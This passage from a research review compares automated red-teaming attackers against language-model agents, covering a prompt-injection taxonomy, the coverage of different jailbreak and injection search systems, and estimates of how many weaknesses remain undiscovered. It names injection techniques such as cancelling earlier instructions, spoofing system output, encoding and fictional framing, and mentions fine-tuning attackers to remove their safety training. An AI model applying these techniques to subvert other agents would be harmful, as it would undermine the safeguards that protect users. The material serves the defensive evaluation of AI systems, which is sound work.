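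Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling software, in which 27 students looked for planted faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests. In one program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed a certain fault, while 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers missed another. From proportions like these, the researchers estimated that two rounds of reading would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected and two rounds of testing 32.9%. One round of each would leave 17.9%, below the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. In a second program the covariance was slightly positive, but one round of each was still the best choice. Each program had only eight planted faults, so the exact percentages are unreliable. In both programs, though, testing was the weaker method, and following a round of reading with testing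 helped more than reading again. A developer choosing a second attacker model could likewise gain more from one that finds different weaknesses than from one with a higher success rate.

### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

Some statistical methods estimate how much a search has left undiscovered. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows one from ecologists, who use the rare species they have seen in a forest to estimate how many they have not seen. If an attacker model has written 500 attacks and five techniques occur exactly once, the chance that its next attack uses a new technique is about 5 in 500, or 1%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) tests the same estimate on simulated software bugs and finds that it tends to be too high rather than too low. Estimators of this kind worked reasonably well when Böhme tested them on six programs with the fuzzer AFL, even though AFL, like the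 search loops here, uses earlier results to choose later inputs.

However, Böhme makes the claim only for species "within the fuzzer's search space". An attacker model's search space is, in effect, whatever the model is at all likely to write. A technique it proposes once in a million attempts adds almost nothing to the 1%, so the estimate can be correct and still leave out a technique that another attacker uses routinely.

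Capture-recapture uses two searches. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of a second catch have marks. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* recalls that the security researcher Dan Geer applied the method to software vulnerabilities about a decade ago. If two testers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ weaknesses and have *k* in common, the estimated total is

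*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *k*

Suppose two testers each find 40 weaknesses, and 20 appear on both lists. The second tester found half of the weaknesses the first tester found, so she probably found about half of all weaknesses, and the total is about 80. Together they found 60, which leaves about 20. If 32 appeared on both lists instead, the estimated total would drop to 50. The testers would have found 48 between them, so only two would seem to remain.

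The second calculation is right if the testers work independently and all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If the testers have similar habits, they will find more of the same weaknesses than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low. The true total could still be 80, with 32 weaknesses undiscovered instead of two, if the correlation between the testers' misses were 0.6. Unequal difficulty also lowers the estimate, because both testers find the easy weaknesses. If the testers deliberately divide the techniques between them, they will find few of the same weaknesses, and the estimate will be too high.

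Other fields have had this problem. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes how Lawrence and Giles used the overlap between search engines in 1998 to estimate the size of the indexable web. It says they treated the answer as a lower bound because a page covered by one engine was more likely to be covered by another. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, attributes underestimates of the remaining faults to assumptions that real projects don't fully meet. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* found that no model was accurate enough when there were too few inspectors.

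People who look for bugs with AI already find many of the same ones. In the Linux kernel's *security bugs* documentation, the maintainers ask anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. These may also be the easiest bugs to find. With so many duplicates, a capture-recapture estimate of the remaining bugs would be low even if many remain. Estimates from similar attacker models are therefore best used as a lower bound, which is still informative when it is high.

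### Why a technique may be missing from the results

If a technique is absent from an evaluation's list of successful attacks, the target may resist it. But the attacker model may also never have proposed it, or have written it badly, or the judge may have marked a real success as a failure. On any one attempt, the chance that the technique gets onto the list (leaving false alarms aside) is

*p* × *s* × TPR

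where *p* is the chance that the attacker model proposes it, *s* is the chance that the resulting attack works on the target, and TPR is again the judge's rate of recognising real successes. If any of the three is close to zero, the technique will probably be missing.

To find out whether the attacker model proposed the technique, an evaluator needs a log of every attempt, with each attack labeled by its content. The log should include failed attacks, refusals and discarded drafts. *AutoPI*, for instance, skips attacks it can't parse, so they never reach the target and aren't counted as attempts. A search that stops at its first success may also never reach techniques near the end of its list.

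Finding a judge's errors requires people to re-mark a random sample of the replies it labeled failures, as well as those it labeled successes, because the two checks can give very different results. In an audit described in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge missed few real successes, but annotators confirmed only about 60% of the successes it reported. A judge like that will rarely leave a working technique off the list, but it may add some that don't work.

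Badly written attacks and a resistant target are harder to tell apart, because both lower *s*. To find out which is responsible, the evaluator has to try well-made attacks of the same kind from another source, such as a human expert or a different attacker model, on the same target with the same goals. In *AutoPI*'s tests, splitting an instruction into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion never worked in the system's main search, but each worked for a rival attacker against the same target, so the target was vulnerable to all three. If well-made attacks also fail, that is evidence of resistance but not proof, because a true success rate of about 3% is still plausible even after 100 independent failures.

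When two evaluations miss the same weaknesses, a similar experiment can help show whether the attacker models share preferences or the attacks are difficult for both. The evaluator gives both models the same fixed number of attempts at every technique on a list, so that their preferences no longer decide what they try. If the joint misses mostly disappear, the models' shared preferences were the main cause. If they remain, and the judge is reliable, the techniques are either hard for both models to carry out or work on the target only occasionally.

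## Audits of which kinds of attack automated attackers find

An attacker can reach a high success rate with a single technique, so researchers must audit it to learn how many it can use. They choose a list of techniques, run the attacker on a target, label each successful attack with the techniques it contains, and count the techniques that worked at least once. This count is the attacker's technique coverage. If researchers audit several attackers the same way on the same target, they can also see which techniques every attacker missed.

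### PIAtlas, a list of injection techniques

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) drew up such a list for prompt injection, called PIAtlas. It classifies injections only by how they are built, whereas many earlier lists mix this with where the attacker hides the injection and what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis start from a fixed request, such as getting an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address, and identify six other parts of the text that an attacker could change to make the model comply. Each part is a class in PIAtlas.

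| Class | What the attacker changes | Examples | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier instructions, or presenting the request as a step in the user's task | 7 |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Imitating system formatting, or faking a tool's output | 5 |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to inspect | Encoding the request, or switching language | 8 |
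| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming authority, or appealing to emotion | 7 |
| Scenario framing | The situation the model thinks it is in | Giving the model a persona, or wrapping the request in fiction | 4 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding a refusal, or forcing a fixed format | 3 |

The 34 techniques divide further into 131 sub-techniques, and a single injection can combine several of them. Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes an approximation. They tested them against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes. 779 categories fitted at least one of the six classes, the other 709 described something other than construction, and none needed a seventh class. This is decent evidence for the classes but weaker evidence for the list of 34 techniques, which they expect to grow as new attacks appear.

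A language model can apply the labels fairly consistently. On 300 injections, its labels matched the first author's with an F1 score (a measure that falls with both missed and wrong labels) of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. However, the first author helped write the definitions, so an outsider might read them differently.

### Four attackers against the same model

Damianakis and Psounis then used PIAtlas to compare their own attacker with three others in *AutoPI*, from November 2026. The other three all aim for as many successes as possible:

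- PIMiner, from Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, keeps a library of strategies that have worked before. For each test case it looks up the most relevant ones, writes an injection, and revises it after each failure.
- CtH, from Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, is a small model that they trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for injections that work. An untrained attacker never succeeds against a robust target and so has nothing to learn from. They therefore trained it against three OpenAI models in turn, from the least robust to the most.
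- AutoDojo, from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, keeps a leaderboard of injections. In each round a model works out why the entries scored as they did, then writes a new one using an open-ended menu of strategies. Ma and colleagues call this "in effect, an evolutionary search".

The fourth attacker, AutoPI's own, works through the taxonomy. It first tries the seed, a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo and is written to look like a message from the user. If the seed fails, a model writes one short injection for each of 132 sub-techniques (PIAtlas's 131 and one that Damianakis and Psounis added), then three rewrites of each injection that failed. The search stops at the first success and makes at most 529 attempts. Damianakis and Psounis also ran two other versions, one that sweeps the taxonomy without the rewrites and one that repeatedly rewrites the seed without the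 taxonomy.

The main target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tested on 949 cases from AgentDojo's four environments. AutoDojo ran on only three because it doesn't support the fourth, an office workspace. To measure coverage, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label the techniques in the first successful injection from every test case, three separate times. Claude saw only the injection's text, not the attacker's name or intended technique. A technique counted if at least two of the three labellings included it.

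| Attacker | Attempts behind the ASR | ASR, three shared environments | ASR, all four | Techniques reached, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 41 | 96.9% | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 81.7% | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoDojo | 99, plus 5 replays | 62.2% | not run | 21 | 18.9 |
| Full sweep | 529 | 73.6% | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| Sweep without rewrites | 133 | 50.8% | 24.4% | 26 | 21.3 |
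| Seed rewriting only | 601 | 86.9% | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |

The number of attempts differs between attackers because Damianakis and Psounis tried to give each one the same amount of computing, including any used for training, and one PIMiner attempt uses far more than one attempt of the sweep. AutoDojo used about three times its share. For the technique counts, they let CtH and PIMiner continue to 100 attempts.

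The full sweep reached nine more techniques than any of the three other methods, but had a lower attack success rate than two of them. CtH broke about twice as many test cases as the sweep, but with very little variety. More than 99% of its successes contained a claim of authority, more than 99% presented the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task, and 95% contained an argument that the agent was obliged to comply. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes. AutoDojo instructs its model to change strategy when one is exhausted, but five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of its successes.

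The sweep leads partly because it made more attempts. After 100 attempts per test case, it had found 24 techniques, only two more than PIMiner. An attacker with more successes is also more likely to have a rare technique among them, which helped CtH (788 labelled successes) and PIMiner (about 560) more than the full sweep (about 400) or AutoDojo (about 240). When Damianakis and Psounis drew 98 successes from each attacker, the sweep's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to two and a half.

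### What the three attackers missed together

The three rivals reached 28 techniques between them, so all three missed the same six, including encoding, language switching and fiction. PIMiner missed 12 of the 34 techniques on its own, and CtH and AutoDojo missed 13 each. If their misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be

34 × (12/34) × (13/34) × (13/34) ≈ 1.8

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If each attacker missed a random selection of techniques from the list, all three would miss six or more of the same techniques in only about one audit in a thousand. A developer who had run PIMiner and then added the other two attackers would have gone from finding 22 techniques to finding 28, but she would have found about 32 if the misses were independent.

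The target's resistance also cannot explain the six techniques, because each of them worked in the full sweep. The three techniques that the sweep missed worked for rivals, so every technique on the list appeared in some successful injection against this model.

The six techniques that all three attackers missed may still have worked much less often than others, and unequal difficulty could produce six joint misses without any shared habits. Suppose that eight of the 34 techniques are so hard to use on this target that any attacker misses each one nine times out of ten, and that attackers miss each of the rest about one time in five. Three attackers with nothing else in common would then miss about six techniques together on average. The data show signs of unequal difficulty. Scenario framing makes up 13 of the 132 sub-techniques in the sweep, about 10%, but only 16 of the full sweep's roughly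 400 successes, about 4%. The sweep's order may explain some of this gap, since the sweep tries most of structural spoofing first and stops as soon as something works.

AutoDojo also had fewer opportunities than the others. It skipped the workspace environment, which holds 560 of the 949 test cases, and might have found some of the six techniques there. It looks for injections that work across several user requests, while each injection in the sweep is written for a single known request. The excess of joint misses is therefore good evidence that running several attackers of this sort adds less than their separate results would suggest, but it can't establish how much of the overlap comes from the attackers' own tendencies.

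### The part played by the search

All four attackers ran on Qwen models, according to the appendix to *AutoPI*. CtH is a trained version of Qwen3-4B, a small model. PIMiner, AutoDojo and the sweep all used Qwen3.6-35B, the same model as the target. PIMiner and AutoDojo let it reason before answering, but the sweep did not. So the model was able to write a working injection in another language or inside a piece of fiction when told to. A lack of ability therefore can't be the main reason these techniques are absent from PIMiner's and AutoDojo's attacks. CtH is harder to judge because its model is much smaller and had been changed by reinforcement learning.

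Comparing AutoPI's versions with each other is cleaner, because only the search changes while the model, judge and target stay the same. With 529 attempts per test case, the version that rewrites the seed succeeded on 67.0% of cases and used 20 techniques, while the full sweep succeeded on 42.9% and used 31. In 99% of the seed version's successes, the attack kept at least one technique from the seed. That version found all 20 techniques within its first 100 attempts, and later attempts brought more successes but no new techniques.

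A good seed thus raised the success rate but narrowed the range of techniques, while a bad one improved neither. Damianakis and Psounis reused the AgentDojo seed on IPI Arena, a different benchmark with 41 test cases, and the unaltered seed broke none of them. Rewriting it broke 12 cases, compared with 14 for the full sweep, and again used fewer techniques. Both differences favor the full sweep, but they are too small to mean much.

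These results fit the idea that when an attacker model chooses the technique, its prior narrows the search. But the audit labelled only successful attacks, so it can't show whether PIMiner and AutoDojo never proposed a fictional frame or proposed many that failed.

In *ASPIRE*, a Google-led team (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a different way of counting. Their attacker has two parts. One looks for new kinds of vulnerability in an agent, and the other follows up on promising ones. The team ran each part alone and then both together against an agent built on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

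| Version | ASR | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Following up only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Of the two single-part versions, the one with the higher success rate found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. This is partly because the follow-up part could work only on candidates that ASPIRE had identified before it ran any tests. The totals also do not measure how many techniques were covered, because He and colleagues count each combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place to plant the text as one vulnerability. The 96 combinations cover 43 consequences and 40 places but only six injection methods, so most of the variety lies in what the agent did and where the text was hidden.

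Even so, their results show that measuring coverage can change which defence a developer chooses. They tested three defences, and the detector PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate the most on both of their benchmarks. But it left 84 of the 96 vulnerabilities, while another defence, MELON, left 78. A developer who wanted to remove as many vulnerabilities as possible might therefore pick MELON, even though PI-Guard lowered the success rate more. None of the three defences eliminated any of the six methods.

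Pai, Shah and Patel (2026), in *NAAMSE*, report a much smaller test of a search that could rewrite its current attack, jump to a different part of a large collection of attacks, or do both. Over ten rounds, the combined search had an average severity score of 80 out of 100. Rewriting alone averaged 55, and six of its ten scores were close to 53 although it tried nine kinds of rewriting. Jumping alone averaged 43. It reached the maximum score once but could not develop what it had found. Each version ran only once, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as target, judge and rewriter, and the score measures the severity of failures, not their variety. The test illustrates how a search gets stuck, but the averages could easily change in a second run.

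### How far the labels and the list decide the result

Damianakis and Psounis wrote the list, built an attacker that follows it, and scored all the attackers against it. They recognise that this could be circular, and checked with a measure that doesn't use PIAtlas. They masked the attacker's goal in each injection, then used two different encoders, models that convert text to a vector (a list of numbers that represents its content or style). With each encoder, they measured how far apart the vectors of each attacker's successful injections were.

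The sweep's advantage over PIMiner mostly disappears in this check. With 98 successes each, the sweep was barely ahead of PIMiner on the first encoder, with an average distance of 0.47 compared with 0.45, and behind it on the second. Once Damianakis and Psounis left out the test cases that the seed could break by itself, the sweep led on both encoders. Among the adaptive attackers, AutoDojo had the least varied injections on both encoders. So AutoDojo's lack of variety doesn't depend on the taxonomy, but the sweep's ranking above PIMiner partly does.

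A label records that a technique is present in a successful injection but doesn't show that the technique made it succeed. If an injection claims authority, invokes an obligation and sets a format, all three get credit, and finding out which mattered would require removing them one at a time and retesting. The rivals' injections averaged five or six sub-technique labels each, compared with about two for the sweep's, so the rivals probably get more undeserved credit.

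The audit may also err in the opposite direction, by missing techniques that PIMiner and CtH did use. Anthropic's safety filter blocked about 5% of the labelling calls, and the audit dropped texts with fewer than two sets of labels. This removed about 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of CtH's. If the filter is more sensitive to some techniques than to others, successes that used those techniques are more likely to have been dropped. One more labelled success using a technique would be enough to turn it from a joint miss into a hit.

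Among the successful attacks from the sweep without rewrites, 78% used the technique that the program had requested. In the rest, the model had written something else, or the labellers disagreed about what it had written. Because the audit labelled attacks by content, it avoided the misfiling that Rainbow Teaming's grid allows.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how finely the list divides attacks. PIMiner and CtH each reached all six classes and AutoDojo reached five, so an audit by class would have found almost no gap. Of the 132 sub-techniques, the full sweep reached 78 and the three rivals together reached 63. All three rivals missed the other 69, again more than the roughly 43 expected if their misses were independent. At this level, though, some of the missed sub-techniques may not work on the target at all.

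If PIMiner had produced an injection technique that isn't on the list, it would have gone uncounted or been counted under an existing category. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that a different taxonomy would give different coverage values, and they have not yet run their attacker with one. The figure of 31 out of 34 is therefore best used to compare attackers, not as evidence that the sweep found over 90% of the ways to attack the model.

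Counting only the first success may matter more than any of this. *AutoPI* presents the rule as a conservative choice, since a sweep that continued after succeeding would probably find more techniques. But the rule also lowers the measured variety of attackers that try their best technique first. CtH broke 42.6% of the test cases on its first attempt, so no technique in its other 99 attempts on those cases could count. The audit therefore measures the variety among first successes, which may be much less than the variety an attacker would show if it kept going. To measure that fuller variety, an evaluator would have to run every attacker to the end of its budget and label every success.

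### Harder targets, smaller benchmarks and other models

Too few attacks succeeded on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model and the most robust target in the audit, for the coverage figures to support a ranking. Out of 97 test cases, the full sweep broke six, and PIMiner and CtH broke five each. AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it could run. *AutoPI* reports 25% to 400% higher class-level coverage than its rivals on this target, based on five classes against four, two and one. The unmodified seed had broken four of the 97 cases by itself. All four of AutoDojo's successes used the same text, which only stated the attacker's goal. Excluding the cases the seed could break, the sweep had two successes with usable labels and no rival had more than one.

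On IPI Arena the order was reversed. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner showed about 17 techniques, CtH between 13 and 14, and the full sweep about nine. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to PIMiner packing around five techniques into each injection, and they found the same order on AgentDojo when they sampled only eight successes per attacker. The sweep needed about 60 successes to show the most techniques. A second cause was that the attacker model, Qwen, refused some of the goals. About a quarter of the sweep's attempts therefore produced no usable injection, and the sweep tried fewer of the sub-techniques on its list.

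Damianakis and Psounis never repeated the audit with a different attacker model, which is the largest gap in the evidence. PIMiner, CtH and AutoDojo all ran on Qwen and missed the same six techniques. They may have missed them because of something in Qwen models, because searches that reward only success tend to miss them, or because the techniques are difficult for anybody. Wang and colleagues originally ran PIMiner on Claude Opus 4.7, and that version might have missed different techniques.

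Wang and colleagues also gave PIMiner's strategy library to six models outside the Claude family. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, adding the library raised the success rate within ten attempts against GPT-4o mini from 14% to 52%. The library therefore helps other models succeed, but Wang and colleagues did not report which techniques those models used.

He and colleagues come closer, because they ran ASPIRE with four attacker models and measured how evenly each one's discoveries were spread across injection methods and harmful consequences. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, all four models scored between 0.77 and 0.79 for injection methods, but their scores for consequences ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.90 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The scores for injection methods may vary less because ASPIRE picks the method from a short list before the model writes the attack, which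 gives the model less influence over it. The scores don't measure overlap, so two models with the same score could have found the same vulnerabilities or completely different ones.

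## Experiments that change the attacker model or the mutation operator

The *AutoPI* audit used only Qwen models as attackers, so it could not isolate the attacker model's influence. The direct way to isolate it is to change only the attacker model and keep the target, goals, judge and number of attempts fixed. Few researchers do this, and most treat it as a side check. Chao and colleagues swapped PAIR's attacker and reported success rates and queries per success in a table that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reproduces. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) replaces Mixtral with Vicuna to check that its method generalises. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) compares several search loops but runs them all on one attacker, Qwen2.5-7B. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 in the same loop and counted successful injections. None of the experiments in this section lists which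 weaknesses two attackers both found and which only one found.

### Two attacker models in seven search loops

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested seven search methods, first with Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker and then with Mistral 7B, two models of similar size chosen to keep a gap in ability from confusing the comparison. Each search could send a target up to 100 attacks per harmful request. The table gives the average attack success rate over five targets for two standard sets of requests. AutoDAN breeds a pool of attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies, and ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside a ready-made scenario.

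| Search method | JailbreakBench: Qwen / Mistral | HarmBench: Qwen / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.4% / 99.4% | 98.7% / 99.7% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 77.2% / 66.4% | 65.9% / 67.9% |
| TAP | 71.6% / 68.8% | 70.3% / 73.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 60.6% / 67.0% | 61.7% / 66.8% |
| PAIR | 54.4% / 62.6% | 60.8% / 65.4% |
| AutoDAN | 44.2% / 36.8% | 27.7% / 49.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 39.8% / 32.0% | 43.7% / 40.0% |

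Most of the changes are modest, and some are probably noise. Best-of-N, which scrambles the text at random, scored 81.3% in one HarmBench table and 78.4% in the other, even though it uses no attacker model. But the averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On JailbreakBench, switching to Mistral raised AutoDAN's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B from 41% to 75% and cut its rate against GPT-4o from 65% to 18%. On HarmBench, the same switch raised the GPT-4o rate from 29.5% to 40%. It is unclear how much of this would reproduce, because the study's error estimates leave out variation between runs of the same attack.

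Changing the kind of attack affected success rates much more than changing the attacker model. Against gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, six of the seven methods succeeded on no more than 34% of HarmBench requests with either attacker model. Without an attacker model, eight fixed templates that disguise a request as a coding task succeeded on 83.5%, and five simple encodings succeeded on 76.5%. Encoding was also among the six techniques that all three rival attackers missed in the *AutoPI* audit. ReNeLLM, the one method that nearly always succeeded, gets part of its structure from its designers rather than the attacker model.

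In another test, with 20 attempts per request and GPT-4o as the judge, TAP had a higher success rate than the fixed coding templates on both GPT-5 (50% vs. 33%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (43% vs. 11%).

### How much depends on the attacker's capability

Attackers can differ in skill as well as in habits, and the difference in skill may be larger. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested 22 attacker models on 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. They used 50 HarmBench requests and four attacks: PAIR, TAP, PAP (a set of persuasion techniques) and Crescendo (which escalates over a conversation). An attack counted as successful on a request if any of up to 25 attempts worked. To keep the attackers' refusals from distorting the results, they first fine-tuned every attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples, which removed most of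 its safety training.

As a measure of capability they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's success rate, averaged over the targets, rose almost linearly with its score. For a single target, what mattered was the gap between the two models' scores. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, both as shares between 0 and 1, the gap is

δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

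The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a straight line for each target, using the best of the four attacks for each pair:

logit(ASR) = *k*δ + *b*

With the median line's values of *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, an attacker that scores 60% should succeed on about 65% of the requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 60%, and 8% against one that scores 80%.

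The line fits some model families much better than others. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets predicted results well for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. Llama 3 targets were harder to break at the same gap, and four early Llama models were so much more robust than expected from their scores that Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median. They suspect heavy safety training is the reason. Llama 2 is known for refusing harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B may have been trained on attacks. They can't check this because developers rarely publish how much effort they put into such training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

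Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may also not hold for trained attackers. CtH is probably an example, since it runs on a 4-billion-parameter model but had the highest success rate in the *AutoPI* audit.

These results don't show whether two equally capable attackers find the same weaknesses. The study reports the highest success rate for each pair, and a stronger attacker could achieve a higher rate either by finding everything a weaker one finds and more, or by finding different weaknesses. The design also removes some differences between attackers that would matter in practice. Every attacker got the same instructions for a given attack, and the shared fine-tuning eliminated refusals that would otherwise have left each attacker with its own gaps.

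One of their side experiments bears on where the prior enters. They ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the judge inside the loop. Better judges were better at picking the most promising attack, but the share of requests for which at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded barely changed. In a loop like PAIR, the attacker model seems to determine which attacks are found, while the judge mostly determines how they are ranked. A search that builds new attacks from the ones the judge scores highest, over many generations, could behave differently.

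### Four attackers with the same instructions

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models identical instructions and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only when the target's answer got the highest harm score. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 63 of the 70 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 61, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50, and Qwen3 235B on nine.

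The differences had a lot to do with how the attacker models behaved. Qwen3 often told the target its strategy, or got confused about its role and began steering the conversation towards safety. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini tended to stop once they had an answer, while Grok kept asking for more detail.

Because the study also gives a combined total, it allows a rough check on overlap. Together the four attackers succeeded on all but two requests. If their misses had been independent, the expected number of joint misses would have been

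70 × (7/70) × (9/70) × (20/70) × (61/70) ≈ 0.2

Two is more than 0.2, but it is too small a number to support a firm conclusion, and two unusually hard requests would explain it. Developers may find it more useful to know that the other three attackers, between them, succeeded on five of the seven requests where DeepSeek-R1 failed. Another run of DeepSeek-R1 might have succeeded on some of those too.

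The study provides less evidence about the techniques attackers use than about the requests they break. Flattery or rapport-building appeared in 85% of the attackers' messages, an educational or research setting in 69%, and a hypothetical scenario in 66%, but these figures combine all four attackers, so they don't show how the attackers differ. The instructions listed all three techniques, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond that list. An experiment that swaps the attacker model but keeps a list of suggested techniques may therefore understate how much the models' own preferences differ.

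### Changing the mutation operator

The complementary experiment keeps the attacker model and changes the instruction it follows when it rewrites an attack. Shelar and Desell (2025), in *ToxSearch*, compared 12 mutation operators in an evolutionary search for questions that draw toxic replies. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the variants, another copy answered them, and Google's Perspective API scored the answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The search ran ten times for 50 generations. Seven of the operators show the range:

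| Operator | Refused or unusable | Reached the top tier, of all variants | Reached the top tier, of usable new variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new question after seeing the ten best | 44% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Replace a word with an antonym | 5% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 13% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Translate into Hindi and back | 20% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Paraphrase | 40% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
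| Fuse the ideas of two questions | 56% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Join similar sentences from two questions | 0% | 2.0% | 8.7% |

Shelar and Desell recommend small word changes as the best use of a limited budget because they rarely fail and have steady effects. But the operator that sees the ten best questions produced more top-tier variants per attempt, even though 44% of its variants were unusable. The ranking by success is also uncertain. Only one of the 66 pairs of operators differed significantly in the share of all variants that reached the top tier, while 34 differed in the share that were unusable.

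The operators differ most clearly in how often Llama refused the task or did it badly. When Llama was asked to merge two questions by fusing their ideas, more than half of the results were unusable, but none were when the operator joined existing sentences. Shelar and Desell acknowledge that a more permissive model might well reverse parts of the ranking. Separating the operator's effect from the model's would require running the same 12 operators on several models.

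They also tried the 437 best questions on six other models. Average toxicity was 0.34 on the original target and between 0.16 and 0.24 on the others. Part of that drop is probably a selection effect, since each question was chosen because it scored high once on the original target. According to the paper's conclusion, transfer was strongest within the Llama family, to which the original target belongs, but the paper's figures contradict this. Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest average, at 0.24, while the two small Llama 3.2 models averaged 0.16 and 0.19 and gave by far the most refusals.

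Comparisons between operators also depend heavily on the judge. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) applied seven operators to 97 requests and sent the 1,836 variants to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but answered the variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these. In the rest, either the variant had lost its harmful intent or the model had not really complied. The 19 came from five of the seven operators, and Moshood and colleagues decline to rank the operators. If the classifiers alone determined the ranking, an operator could come first by turning harmful requests into harmless ones.

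*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) changes both the operator and the attacker within one search. It looks for ordinary failures, such as ignoring a length limit or choosing the wrong tool, rather than harmful output. Llama 3.3 70B makes the first attempt, and if that fails, GPT-4o-mini makes up to four more. The search eventually found a failure from each of the 45 starting tasks, though the target was a deliberately weak model, Llama 3.1 8B.

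The switch can't show that GPT-4o-mini finds things that Llama misses. GPT-4o-mini saw only the tasks on which Llama had failed once, and Llama never got a second attempt at them. Running both models on all 45 tasks with equal attempts would have cost little and answered the question. Khandelwal's results do suggest that the best operator depends on the task. Adding a misleading detail earned the full average reward on reasoning and tool-use tasks but only 0.33 on instruction-following tasks. But the samples are small, and the program favoured whichever operator had already done well on that kind of task.

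### An analogy from penetration testing

Software suits this kind of experiment because researchers can plant the weaknesses and know exactly what there is to find. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran each of four models 100 times against a server with three deliberately vulnerable services, giving all four the same instructions.

| Attacker | Broke all three services | Distinct paths in 100 runs | Read the stored passwords |
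|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | 48 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 28 | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 98 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25% | 69 | 60% |

A tester who chose Gemini as the most reliable attacker would almost never see it read the passwords. Qwen, which came last on full success, read them most often, and in 57% of runs it went on to try them on another service, which Gemini never did. This can happen because listing the files was enough to succeed on the file service, so a run could count as complete without opening the file that held the passwords.

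The count of 98 paths can overstate how much the attacks varied, because a path is the order in which a run went through the stages of an attack, and two different paths can exploit exactly the same weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini's runs were also longer, averaging 24 steps compared with 16 for Gemini, which leaves more room for variation.

Erdem documents several differences between the runs besides the model. Qwen kept its whole conversation in memory while the other three saw only recent messages, which could account for some of its success in reusing passwords. Claude ran at a higher randomness setting, and failures at its provider cut short 39 of its runs. The comparison between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini is the least affected by these differences, and the rate of reading passwords was 2% for one and 52% for the other.

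### When the attacker refuses to attack

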